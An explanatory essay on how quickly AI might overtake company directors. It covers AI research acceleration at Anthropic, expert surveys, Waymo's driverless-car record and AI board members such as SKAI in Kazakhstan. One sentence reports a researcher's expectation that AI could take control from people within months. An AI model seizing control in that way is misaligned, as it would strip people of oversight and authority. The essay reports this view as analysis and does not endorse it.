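In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI progress is more likely to speed up than to slow before or soon after AI matches directors. They estimate that total human research effort is growing by less than 5 percent a year, and that the total mental work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast.

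Several trends contribute to this growth. Each year, the computing power used to train the best models grows about 4.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given performance to about a third. Improvements made after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools, add the equivalent of roughly another threefold increase. With these gains combined, the best models improve as if developers had multiplied their training computing power by more than 30 each year. Developers also keep adding chips to run the models.

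As long as AI does a tiny share of research, its growth hardly changes the total. Suppose people do 100 units of research a year, growing by 4 percent, while AI does one unit and its contribution grows tenfold each year. The total rises by 13 percent in the first year, from 101 to 114, and more than fivefold in the third, from 208 to more than 1,100. On this argument, progress speeds up at about the time AI's contribution equals that of people, and some of the extra effort would go into improving AI itself. People call this loop, in which AI helps to build better AI, recursive self-improvement.

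How soon AI overtakes directors after matching them depends on when AI begins to speed up its own development, as well as by how much. This begins when AI can do the work of AI researchers, much of which is programming. If AI reaches that point before it can do a director's job, it may already be improving very fast when it matches directors. This is the strongest reason to expect AI to go from matching to overtaking directors faster than it did with chess players, since chess programs did not improve themselves in this way.

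But progress does not grow in proportion to research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a large speed-up in mathematics and computer science, and a smaller one where research depends on slow or expensive experiments. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, makes a similar point about AI companies that now produce far more code per person. Suppose half of a researcher's work is coding and the other half is something AI can't do, and every project needs both. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, she would finish only twice as many projects. Kwa says this is his own view and that colleagues at METR disagree.

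### Measurements inside AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have both measured how much AI contributes to their research. OpenAI reported in November that agents complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, but that people remain central to the work. Success ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. In October, the median researcher's use of agents would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices. Researchers said they would give up a median of 30 percent of their team's computing power to keep the agents for three months. They evidently find the agents valuable, but neither figure measures how much faster OpenAI's models improve.

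Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February, although its own models made the ratings. Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The blogger thezvi quotes this estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, his review of METR's outside investigation at Anthropic.

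METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The speed-up was 1.9 times on Anthropic's index of test scores, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not explain the speed-up. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports the researchers' estimate that AI use could account for about 80 percent of the acceleration. On that estimate, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20 percent without AI.

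These results supersede Anthropic's earlier finding that AI had not produced a sustained twofold acceleration. Anthropic had estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in one recent model's documentation and at 1.7 times in another's. METR's estimate is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report on this risk did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it neglected the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

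Outsiders can't check most of the case for a doubling. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered these estimates very weak evidence.

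The acceleration may have other explanations. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. He also points out that, in the public record, Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. A company can improve quickly for a while by copying known methods, so its pace may not show how fast the best AI will improve.

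Doubling the pace would shorten the crossing, but not necessarily to months. In the reliability example, it would cut 14 months to 7 if the underlying doubling time were four months. Using the faster 89-day rate as well could count some of the gain twice, because recent doubling times may already include some of AI's help to researchers. The doubled pace applies to well-specified tasks, so a director's judgement may not improve twice as fast.

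METR saw no evidence of important bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the investigation and it isn't confident in this conclusion. Beyond a year, small differences in assumptions have large effects. METR's January note mentions an AI Futures Project forecasting model in which changing one uncertain number, for how much harder or easier each successive doubling becomes, can move the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

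Developers or governments could also slow progress on purpose. If they did so because AI was approaching human ability at dangerous tasks, the slowdown might come just as AI was matching directors. So the claim that nothing will slow progress at parity is partly a prediction about politics.

### What experts have predicted

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 about how long AI would take to go from the human level to far above it. Respondents were asked to assume that a machine could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and to estimate the chance that a machine would then greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median estimate was 10 percent within 2 years of reaching the human level and 75 percent within 30 years.

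This question suits the dispute about directors because it covers the move from matching a typical person to surpassing the best one. People who had attended conferences on general AI gave medians of 15 and 90 percent, while the most-cited AI researchers gave 5 and 50 percent. Only 170 of the 549 people invited took part, and many of them had attended conferences that the survey's organisers had run.

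A later survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), also reports a median of 10 percent for two years, with the middle half of the answers between 1 and 25 percent. The respondents were 352 machine-learning researchers questioned in 2016, about a fifth of those contacted. But they started from a higher level, a machine that already does every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and estimated the chance that AI would be vastly better still within two years. AI would already have overtaken directors at that starting level, so the answers concern what happens afterwards.

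Both surveys suggest that most experts at the time thought AI was unlikely to overtake humans within two years of matching them, whereas on the overtaking view it would take only months. But the answers are old. Most respondents had never seen a language model that could hold a conversation, and those in the 2016 survey expected AI to manage high-school essays only by 2026, several years later than it did. That is a reason to give their low figures less weight, though someone can be too pessimistic about when AI reaches the human level and still be right about how long the next step takes.

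Forecasts became much more aggressive after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger behind thezvi puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research by the end of 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, unlike the AI Futures Project, which thinks it more likely. He would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, unless people act to slow development. He also reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI could take control from people within 6 to 12 months.

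These forecasts mostly predict when AI research will be automated, not how long AI will take to go from matching an ordinary professional to passing the best. If they are right, AI could improve quickly from the level of an ordinary director to that of an excellent one, even if the gap in ability is wide. A board would then have less time to test each system before a better one replaced it, and could infer less about the next year's model from a good record with the current one.

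## The case that the gap closes gradually

AI could improve very fast and still take over a director's work gradually. Supporters of the gradual view expect AI to reach the human level in different duties at different times, and they expect people to need years to find out how far they can trust it. They also argue that AI advice can be useful before it beats the best human advice, because most technologies are useful long before they are finished.

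### Useful before parity

An AI adviser that is often wrong can still save a director time, because some answers are much easier to check than to find. Suppose the papers for a board meeting run to 300 pages and a director needs two minutes to read each page, or ten hours in all. An AI flags ten places where a figure seems to contradict last quarter's, and eight of the flags are mistaken. If each flag takes five minutes to check, the director finds the two real contradictions in 50 minutes instead of ten hours, although she can't be sure that the AI found every contradiction. Proponents of the overtaking view object that checking a mediocre adviser takes as much skill as doing the work, and that may be true of some advice, such as a recommendation to merge with a competitor.

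Some supporters also expect only a modest benefit from AI that is better than people at strategy. One guess is that improving a company's overall strategy by 20 percent might raise its profits by only 0.5 percent. Companies often succeed because they carry out many details well or already have a monopoly, and bad decisions often come from conflicts of interest that better analysis wouldn't remove. If that is right, AI passing the best director will matter less than the overtaking view implies. But the guess applies to ordinary years, and avoiding one ruinous merger may save a company.

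### Learning how far to trust it

On the gradual view, people learn which of a system's answers they can rely on by using it. Suppose a director thinks a new system is equally likely to be good, with 90 percent of its answers right, or mediocre, with 60 percent right. She asks ten questions whose answers she can look up, and it gets nine right. A good system would get exactly nine right 39 percent of the time and a mediocre one 4 percent, so she should now be about 91 percent sure that the system is good. This test takes an afternoon, but if she could learn only from acquisitions, and the board made one a year, gathering the same evidence would take ten years.

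This learning could take up much of the time left before AI changes the world. One supporter assumes that transformative AI, which would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, is five years away, and estimates that AI strategists might need about three of those years to become good enough and win the trust of institutions. No calculation supports the three-year figure. The estimate is also compatible with the overtaking view, because it covers the time before AI is capable and trusted, whereas the overtaking view's "months" begin when AI equals the directors.

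### The record of driverless cars

Supporters of the gradual view compare AI advisers with self-driving cars, which began with simple assistance and took on more of the driving over time. The self-driving company Waymo (2017) presented the five levels engineers use to describe this progress. At Level 1 the car helps with one task, such as keeping its distance, and at Level 2 it steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car needs no driver under set conditions, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere.

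Waymo itself did not go through these levels one by one. CleanTechnica's *Google/Waymo Stopped Testing Level 3 Self-Driving Tech After Testers Literally Fell Asleep* (2017) describes 2013 experiments in which the company filmed people using a Level 3 system. Some slept, stared at their phones or put on make-up at speeds of up to 56 miles an hour. Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017) reports that they had become ill-prepared to take control. Trusted Reviews quotes John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, as saying that the company ended this work within a couple of days. He added that better assistance makes drivers more likely to fall asleep.

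The drivers' behaviour is a problem for the claim that people learn how much to trust a system by using it. If a system fails once in a thousand trips, about nine in ten users will see no failure in their first hundred, and they may conclude that it never fails. Similarly, a director who has read forty accurate AI summaries of board papers could stop reading the papers and miss a serious error in the forty-first summary.

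Level 3 has also been of limited use to customers. Mercedes-Benz was the first carmaker to meet the international requirements for it, in December 2021, and sold its Drive Pilot system in Germany from May 2022, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. The American version worked only on certain stretches of highway in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 miles an hour. Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, reports that this version cost $2,500 a year on top of the price of the hardware.

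Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its updated flagship car in 2026. It now favours a Level 2 system that also works in cities but requires the driver to watch the road throughout. It is still developing a faster Level 3 system, and expects to sell Level 4 cars only after 2030. Customers evidently got more from a system that had less authority but more uses. This supports the claim that partial systems are useful, but not that each level is worth more than the last.

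After abandoning Level 3, Waymo expanded by place and type of road, with no driver in the car.

| Date | Waymo's progress |
|---|---|
| January 2009 | Google starts the project |
| 2013 | Experiments with Level 3, which the company then abandons |
| November 2017 | 4 million test miles on public roads |
| October 2020 | Driverless rides open to the public |
| May 2023 | 10,000 rides a week |
| May 2024 | 50,000 rides a week |
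| April 2025 | 250,000 rides a week |
| November 2025 | Freeway rides begin |
| March 2026 | 500,000 rides a week |
| November 2026 | California bans its driverless cars from freeways |

Nearly 12 years passed between the start of Waymo's project and its first driverless rides for the public. Growth was then fast, but it slowed. Rides doubled about every five months between May 2023 and April 2025, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* suggested that at this rate Waymo would reach a million a week by early 2026. It reached 500,000, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, so the latest doubling had taken 11 months. Uber completes 500,000 passenger trips in less than half an hour. In California, Waymo's largest market by miles driven, weekly rides in September 2026 were only about 8 percent above their April peak, according to Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty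 Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

Waymo's share is much larger where it operates. Știrile ProTV's *Robotaxiurile încep să muște serios din piața Uber* cites estimates by the research company YipitData that in June 2026 Waymo took 15 percent of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco and Los Angeles, and 16 percent in Phoenix, counting only trips inside its service area. These shares were slightly lower than in January, but YipitData warns that Waymo's share can appear to fall when it expands into districts where few people use it yet.

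Waymo's cars now seem much safer than human drivers on city streets. By June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. By Waymo's own calculation, which leaves out freeways, they had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than average drivers would have had over the same distance, or about three instead of 58. That difference is too large to be luck, though Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

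This evidence took a long time to collect. An early comparison of Waymo with human drivers covered 7.1 million miles. At the human rate in Waymo's figures, average drivers would have had only one or two serious-injury crashes over that distance, so even if Waymo had none, that would have proved little. Waymo would have needed about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show, with the usual 5 percent risk of error, that its cars had fewer of them than human drivers.

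A driverless car that is excellent on city streets can still do badly at another part of the job, such as freeway driving. Waymo paused its freeway rides in May 2026, partly because its cars had tried to drive through construction sites, and recalled 3,800 vehicles in June. It resumed freeway driving in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing the traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company shows that it has corrected the problem (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

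Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. It suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, but the cars kept running on city streets. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts 15 metropolitan areas with driverless rides. People still help the cars remotely. Hubbard reports about four such interventions per 100 rides in California from July to September, the same rate per mile as in the previous quarter.

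Driving therefore supports the gradual view in two ways. The cars' abilities are uneven, and years after the first driverless rides they carry only a minority of passengers even in their best cities. But Waymo got there by looking for places where the car could do the whole job with nobody in the driving seat, rather than by sharing the driving with a passenger for longer and longer stretches. A board that copied Waymo would hand over complete tasks, such as checking the accounts for inconsistencies, and leave other decisions entirely to people.

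### How advice differs from driving

The slow growth of driverless taxis is poor evidence that AI advice to boards will spread slowly. Waymo needs cars, sensors, depots and maps before it can serve a new city. It had fewer than 4,000 robotaxis in service in June 2026, too few to carry every passenger in America, however well they drove. An AI adviser needs none of this, so a developer can offer a new model to every board in the world on the same day, and a board can start using it at its next meeting. Legal duties and habit may still delay its use.

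AI advice is also safer to try early than a driverless car, because a slightly poor suggestion does no damage until a board acts on it. A car that drives slightly worse than a person can kill somebody on its first trip, so its developer has to wait or pay a safety driver. AI can therefore be useful to directors at a much lower level of ability than a driverless car needs, which strengthens the claim that partial systems have value.

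But driving produces evidence much faster than board work does. It is clear within seconds whether a car has stayed in its lane, and a fleet can drive the same street thousands of times. Even so, Waymo needed millions of miles to establish how often its cars caused serious injuries. Boards have no comparable body of evidence for their largest decisions. AI could spread through boardrooms much faster than driverless cars spread through cities, while directors took longer to learn whether it was any good.

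### Few decisions and late results

The shortage of evidence could also slow the improvement of AI itself. A model learning to program can make millions of attempts, and each can be tested in seconds. A board may approve one large acquisition in several years and wait several more for the result, which still doesn't show what would have happened if the board had said no.

A bad decision can look good because nobody sees what would have happened without it. Suppose a company earns £10 million a year and buys a rival. Three years later it earns £12 million, so the purchase seems to have added £2 million. But if a market boom would have raised its profits to £15 million without the purchase, the decision cost it £3 million a year. A developer who trained an AI on the visible result would be rewarding it for a bad decision.

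A developer could try to solve this by pooling decisions from many companies. A thousand boards that each made ten large decisions a year would supply 10,000 cases a year, if they agreed to share confidential papers. That would make up for the small number of decisions on any one board, but the results would arrive no sooner, and they would describe markets from several years earlier. Each case would also lack the outcome of the option the board rejected. Given enough similar companies, researchers could estimate that outcome by comparing those that bought a rival with those that didn't, but boards that choose to buy usually differ in other ways too.

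Poor feedback makes AI harder to train and test. Its ability will rise slowly if training is difficult, and if testing is difficult, boards will have little reason to hand over authority, even to a system that deserves it. The testing argument is stronger, because an AI may learn much of what it needs for strategy from other work, such as forecasting or running simulated businesses. It could then surpass the best directors before anybody can show that it has.

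Directors have the same trouble learning from experience, and may not be very good at strategy either. Many are former executives, and by one estimate most executives spend less than 20 percent of their time on high-level strategy. Executives are promoted for many other skills, such as managing people. If the human standard is low, AI could reach it without much feedback. The lack of feedback would then explain why both people and AI are far from perfect, but it wouldn't show that AI will take long to improve from the level of an ordinary director to that of the best.

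### Checking strategy in part

Some supporters of the gradual view think the argument from feedback is overstated, because people can check parts of a strategy without waiting for the outcome. They point out that AI has also improved at parts of programming that are hard to score. A test shows whether a program runs, but not whether the code is simple, well documented or easy for somebody else to maintain.

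Forecasts are the most obvious part of a strategy to check, since most strategies depend on predictions that come true or fail within a year. Strategy games such as Civilization V offer another test, because an AI can play them thousands of times and see who wins. However, a game has fixed rules, and a model that plays it well might still be bad at running a company.

Researchers could also ask an AI to predict what a respected expert would conclude after thinking about a question for a week, then compare the prediction with the expert's actual conclusion. This gives a score in days instead of years. But the score measures agreement with the expert, so the test can show that AI has caught up with her but not that it has overtaken her. An AI with better judgement would lose points whenever it was right and the expert was wrong.

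Directors can do simpler checks themselves, such as looking for contradictions and false statements, examining the financial model behind a recommendation, and demanding a detailed argument for any surprising claim. They can also run the same system twice with one thing changed. For example, they could tell it that the chief executive favours a merger, then give it the same figures and say she opposes it. If it recommends the merger the first time and rejects it the second, its advice depends on her opinion rather than the merits. Directors can find this serious fault without waiting to see how any merger turns out.

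A more ambitious proposal uses future AI as a judge. An AI recommends a strategy today, and everyone agrees that the most trusted AI in ten years will score it. Forecasters predict that score, and the board uses their prediction as a rating now. The judge would have evidence of how the company and its market had developed, and might reason better than anyone alive today. But it still couldn't observe how the rejected option would have turned out, and forecasters would have little reason to be careful about a score that arrives in ten years. They might also learn to predict which strategy the judge will score highly rather than which is best.

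These checks help boards, but they also weaken the case that the gap closes gradually, because developers can train AI on anything researchers can score quickly. If partial checks cover most of what makes a strategy good, AI could improve at strategy almost as fast as it has at programming. Some judgments would still be hard to score, such as whether a chief executive is trustworthy or which question the board has failed to ask.

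### A model of unequal duties

A simple model shows how an AI can take years to match a director and then overtake her immediately. Suppose a director has five duties and the AI improves by one unit a year in each, while the director stays the same. The AI matches her at reading accounts in year 0, at forecasting in year 1, at comparing strategies in year 2, at judging executives in year 4 and at keeping colleagues' confidence in year 8. The order and dates are invented.

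If the AI matches the director at a duty in year m, its lead in that duty in year t is t − m. The matching years are 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, which average 3, so its average lead is t − 3. The last column of the table adds up the director's lead in the duties where she is still better. This total measures what she could contribute if the board gave each duty to whichever of the two did it better.

| Year | AI's lead in the five duties | AI's average lead | Director's remaining lead |
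|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, −1, −2, −4, −8 | −3 | 15 |
| 1 | 1, 0, −1, −3, −7 | −2 | 11 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 1, −1, −5 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 4, 3, 2, 0, −4 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 8, 7, 6, 4, 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 9 | 9, 8, 7, 5, 1 | 6 | 0 |

The AI matches the director on average in year 3 but doesn't match her at keeping colleagues' confidence, her strongest duty, until year 8. By then it is 5 units ahead on average, and a moment later it leads in everything. AI therefore overtakes her at once if parity means matching her at the whole job, but the change takes eight years if it is counted from the first duty the AI matched.

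In the model, the shared period also becomes less valuable over time. The director's remaining lead falls from 15 units to 6 in the first three years, so she loses 60 percent of it before AI matches her even on average. She loses the rest over the next five years. A board planning for eight years of shared work should expect most of the human contribution to come early, and from fewer duties each year.

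If AI improves faster, it takes over the director's duties in the same pattern but in less time. An AI that gained two units a year would match her on average after a year and a half and in everything after four years. At 16 units a year, it would match her in everything after six months. At either rate, the AI would be 5 units ahead on average when it matched her at the last duty, because that lead depends only on how unequal her advantages were at the start. If a director's advantages are uneven, AI will therefore take over the duties in stages, but the stages may be too short for a board to learn much from them.

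Real duties aren't all equally important, and two companies could weigh them differently enough to disagree about year 3. They would still agree on the year AI matched the director in every duty, because identifying it requires no weights. That year might never come if colleagues will only confide in another person.

### What would defeat the gradual case

A single advance that improved the AI at every duty could end the shared period early. Suppose that in year 2 of the model, when the AI is still 6 units behind the director at its weakest duty, a new training method adds 6 units to every duty. The AI's leads rise from 2, 1, 0, −2 and −6 to 8, 7, 6, 4 and 0. It now at least matches the director at every duty, six years early, and directors who had expected to widen its role one duty at a time have had two years of experience with it instead of eight.

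Some people expect strategic thinking to be an advance of this kind. They think it is the main thing AI still lacks, and that an AI with it could quickly improve at everything else, including building better AI. Supporters of the gradual view reply that strategic thinking consists of several skills that will probably arrive at different times. They also expect some systems to be brilliant at programming or finance but poor at other kinds of reasoning. One of them guesses that a 10 percent better strategist might make an AI company only about 5 percent more effective in a year. Neither side has measured this effect. So far, AI models' scores have tended to rise together, as a general advance would require, but models still did worse than people on METR's two tests of judgement. If the next models caught up on both at once, the gradual view would look much weaker.

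The gradual view assumes that directors will give AI authority as it builds a record of good advice, so it would also be wrong if they trusted AI too early. People can hand over control before a system is ready for it, as Waymo's testers did when they fell asleep in its self-driving cars. A board that stopped questioning its AI after a few good meetings would have given it most of the authority within a year, whatever its abilities.

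A company might also decide that it doesn't need a human director for every duty AI can't do. Waymo lost access to California's freeways but still carries passengers, because it can earn money on the streets where its cars drive well. A company could likewise leave the confidential conversations to a human chair and let AI do the rest of the board's work. In the model, that becomes possible in year 4, when a person is still better at only one duty. Most of the directors could then lose their seats four years before AI matches any of them at the whole job.

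## AI on real boards so far, and what slows its adoption

Few organisations have formally given AI a place on their board, and in most of the documented cases it advises without a vote. The main exception is SKAI, which has voted on the board of Kazakhstan's national wealth fund since October 2025, although the country's financial regulator says only a person may be a director. Individual directors have started using AI much faster than their boards have made rules for it, so AI can influence board decisions even where the law bars it from being a director.

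### VITAL's disputed vote

In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital fund, made an AI system called VITAL the sixth member of its board. VITAL used more than 50 measures of risk to assess biotechnology companies the fund might invest in.

Accounts differ on whether VITAL had a vote. In *The rise of AI board members*, an International Bar Association overview, Bana and Julka (2026) write that it gained voting rights on investment decisions. In *A New Governance Paradigm is Necessary for AI-Powered Boards*, Kole says it had no vote because Hong Kong company law did not allow one. Kole also quotes the fund's managing director as saying the board had agreed not to make any investment that VITAL did not support.

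Kole's account is more convincing, because that agreement would explain why other people described VITAL as a voting director. The agreement also gave VITAL more power than a vote would have. On a board of six that needs four votes to approve a deal, one member's vote matters only if exactly three of the other five are in favour. If each of the five has an independent 80 percent chance of supporting a deal, VITAL's vote would matter about 20 percent of the time. On the same assumption, most of the five would support 94 percent of deals, and a veto would let VITAL block any of these. But it could not make the board approve a deal that most of the five opposed.

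Bana and Julka credit VITAL with helping to save the fund from collapse. That is hard to establish, because nobody knows which investments the directors would have made without it, and any rule that led them to reject more deals would have prevented some losses. VITAL also did only one part of a director's work.

### Advisers without a vote

International Holding Company, the largest listed company in the United Arab Emirates, appointed an AI board observer called Aiden Insight in February 2024. Axios' *AI shakes up corporate boards* explains that Aiden is the persona of BoardNavigator, a tool that Abu Dhabi's G42 built with Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. It combines the company's data with information about outside markets. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, adds that Aiden follows the discussion in meetings, identifies the main themes and offers analysis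 and recommendations as the directors talk.

Access to company data could let Aiden find things that managers left out of the board papers. But much of the public description of the tool comes from its maker, G42, and a list of functions doesn't show how often directors change their minds because of Aiden.

Lloyds Banking Group was the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) cites an April 2026 report in The Times that executives and directors use the agent to plan agendas, analyse material before important meetings and counter human bias. Bana and Julka describe it as a pilot. The Lloyds agent arrived two years after Aiden but seems to have a smaller role, since its reported work takes place mostly before meetings.

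In 2024 the Real Estate Institute of New South Wales appointed a virtual adviser, Alice Ing, to supply its board with property data. Salesforce's chief executive said in 2018 that he regularly used an AI system called Einstein in his executive meetings, but those were management meetings, not board meetings. Researchers also brought AI into executive meetings at Giesswein, an Austrian company. They found that it helped most by interrupting habitual thinking and slowing decisions enough for people to reflect, but only if the executives engaged critically with its answers.

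| System | Organisation | What it does or did | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL, 2014 | Deep Knowledge Ventures | Scored biotechnology investments | Probably no legal vote, but a veto by agreement |
| Aiden Insight, 2024 | International Holding Company | Analyses company and market data, comments during meetings | Observer without a vote |
| Alice Ing, 2024 | Real Estate Institute of New South Wales | Supplies property data | Adviser |
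| SKAI, 2025 | Samruk-Kazyna | Analyses board papers and gives an opinion on each item | A vote, which the regulator considers unlawful |
| Unnamed agent, 2026 | Lloyds Banking Group | Helps plan agendas and prepare for meetings | Support for directors and executives |

There may be other cases that companies have not announced. Mark Freebairn, who heads the board practice at the recruitment firm Odgers, told Birchall he knows of boards that have given a bot a seat and a vote, though he called this "very uncommon". Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, a firm that administers about 30,000 board meetings a year in 25 countries, said AI mostly summarises papers and tidies up minutes.

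She added that some boards have reportedly used AI to break a deadlock, which is normally the chair's job. If the directors are evenly split and agree to follow the AI, it decides the matter without being a member of the board.

### SKAI's vote in Kazakhstan

Samruk-Kazyna is the fund that manages the Kazakh state's holdings in energy, mining, transport and other industries. The government, its only shareholder, elected an AI system called SKAI to the board on 26 September 2025. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) presents SKAI as a digital independent director with voting rights. SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model and analyses regulations, fund documents and the board's decisions since 2008. According to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026), it works on the fund's own servers and does not use the open internet.

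At its first meeting, in October 2025, SKAI reported on purchases from domestic producers. These had risen by 75 percent in a year, from 411 billion to 721 billion tenge, while the number of producers had fallen from 516 to 497, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). A good director might have asked why so much more money was going to fewer companies. The official account mentions questions from board members about the efficiency of projects, but credits SKAI only with these figures and a forecast that purchases would exceed the year's plan.

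SKAI had taken part in six meetings by early January 2026. The fund's managing director for digitalisation said each meeting had three to seven items, which makes 18 to 42 votes in total. SKAI gave an opinion on every item and voted in favour of practically all of them, as did the other directors.

When the other directors all vote in favour, SKAI's vote doesn't affect the result, and a program that approved everything would have almost the same record. When SKAI was appointed, Fergana News asked whether the appointment was a publicity stunt. The votes aren't enough to settle the question, but SKAI's opinions might be, if they identified problems the other directors had missed.

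SKAI also joins the process late, because committees examine matters before the full board votes. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* lists SKAI on neither the audit committee, which met 20 times in 2025, nor the committee on nominations and pay. The audit committee might have the most use for it, since the AI board in the INSEAD and Wharton experiment was good at reconciling figures. But only independent directors may join that committee. Although the fund introduced SKAI as independent, Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists only four independent directors, all human.

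SKAI's independence from the state is doubtful in any case, because the government elected it, a ministry owns its language model, and the prime minister chairs the board.

Kazakhstan's financial regulator raised a more basic objection when an association of minority shareholders asked about the appointment. The association published the reply in January 2026. According to ТАСС's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*, the regulator answered that only a natural person, meaning a human being, may sit on the board of any joint-stock company, whoever owns it. It added that an independent director must have professional judgement and bear personal responsibility.

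This reply was an interpretation of the law, not a court ruling, and SKAI kept its seat. A stock exchange notice from May 2026, KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), put the number of board members at eight, which matches the fund's own list only if SKAI is counted.

SKAI is currently a pilot. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of a draft stock-market listing document for the fund's railway company, describes SKAI as an additional member appointed "on a pilot basis" to improve transparency and the quality of decisions. The fund's annual report lists it simply as a board member. Neither document gives an end date for the pilot or a standard that SKAI must meet, so it is unclear what result would lead the government to keep or remove SKAI.

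In November 2026 Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov announced that law enforcement was investigating some officials of the Samruk-Kazyna fund. He said this was a specific case and no reason to doubt the whole group of companies, according to Forbes.kz's *Премьер-министр РК Бектенов сделал заявление о фонде «Самрук-Казына»* (2026). President Tokayev has also ordered a review of the fund's management by the end of March 2027, as Kazpravda.kz's *Фонд «Самрук-Қазына» и его компании должны стать «пионерами» внедрения передовых технологий* reports.

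The investigation doesn't show that SKAI failed, because the conduct in question may predate SKAI or may never have come before the board. But an AI director is unlikely to detect misconduct if the documents it receives contain no sign of it.

### Whether a director must be human

Samruk-Kazyna defended the appointment by citing the special law that governs the fund, under which the sole shareholder elects the board. Ospanov, a lawyer at the Kazakh firm Unicase, replies that this only determines who chooses the directors. The special law sets no other conditions for membership, so the general rule that directors must be human still applies.

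Kole reports that the United States and Australia also reserve a director's responsibilities for natural persons. British law is looser, since the Companies Act 2006 requires only that every company have at least one director who is an individual. That rule by itself allows another company to serve as a second director. An AI system is neither an individual nor a company, so it can't serve as a director in its own name.

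Somebody could try to get round this by setting up a company to run the AI and having that company appointed as a director. Some jurisdictions allow companies to be directors, including the Astana International Financial Centre, a zone in Kazakhstan with its own rules. The company would then be legally responsible for the AI's votes, but if it owned little besides the AI, it could not pay for a serious mistake.

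Even if an AI is allowed to vote, somebody has to cast its vote. Samruk-Kazyna's board held 21 meetings in 2025, five in person and 16 by absentee vote. SKAI took part in six, so at least one of those must have been by absentee vote. Ospanov asks who would sign SKAI's ballot, because Kazakh law forbids directors to delegate their duties and a court might regard the signature as delegation.

A defect of this kind could lead a court to invalidate the board's decisions. Under Kazakh law, a director who was absent or voted against a decision can challenge it in court if the board broke the rules in making it. A shareholder can do so if the decision also infringes the shareholder's or the company's rights. Challenges seem unlikely at Samruk-Kazyna, because the fund's sole shareholder appointed SKAI and the directors have agreed on almost everything. Even so, Ospanov advises investors who do business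 with the fund to ask for written assurances of compensation if a court invalidates a decision because of SKAI's part in it.

This gives companies a good reason not to let an AI vote. As an observer, the AI can still provide its analysis without creating new grounds to challenge a bond issue or a merger. The law may therefore keep AI at the observer stage even where directors think highly of its judgement.

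### Who is liable, and how far directors may rely on AI

An AI that votes for a ruinous acquisition can't pay damages, and a ban on serving as a director would not punish it. Bana and Julka write that under present law, responsibility stays with the human directors who use the system. Kole writes that if the law gave AI directors duties of their own, liability would presumably fall on the developers, which she thinks would upend directors' liability insurance.

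This arrangement would be particularly hard to insure. Human directors at different companies mostly make separate mistakes, but a developer might supply the same system to a thousand boards, and one fault could then produce a thousand claims in the same month. A developer facing that risk might charge a great deal for an AI director, or sell its system only as an adviser.

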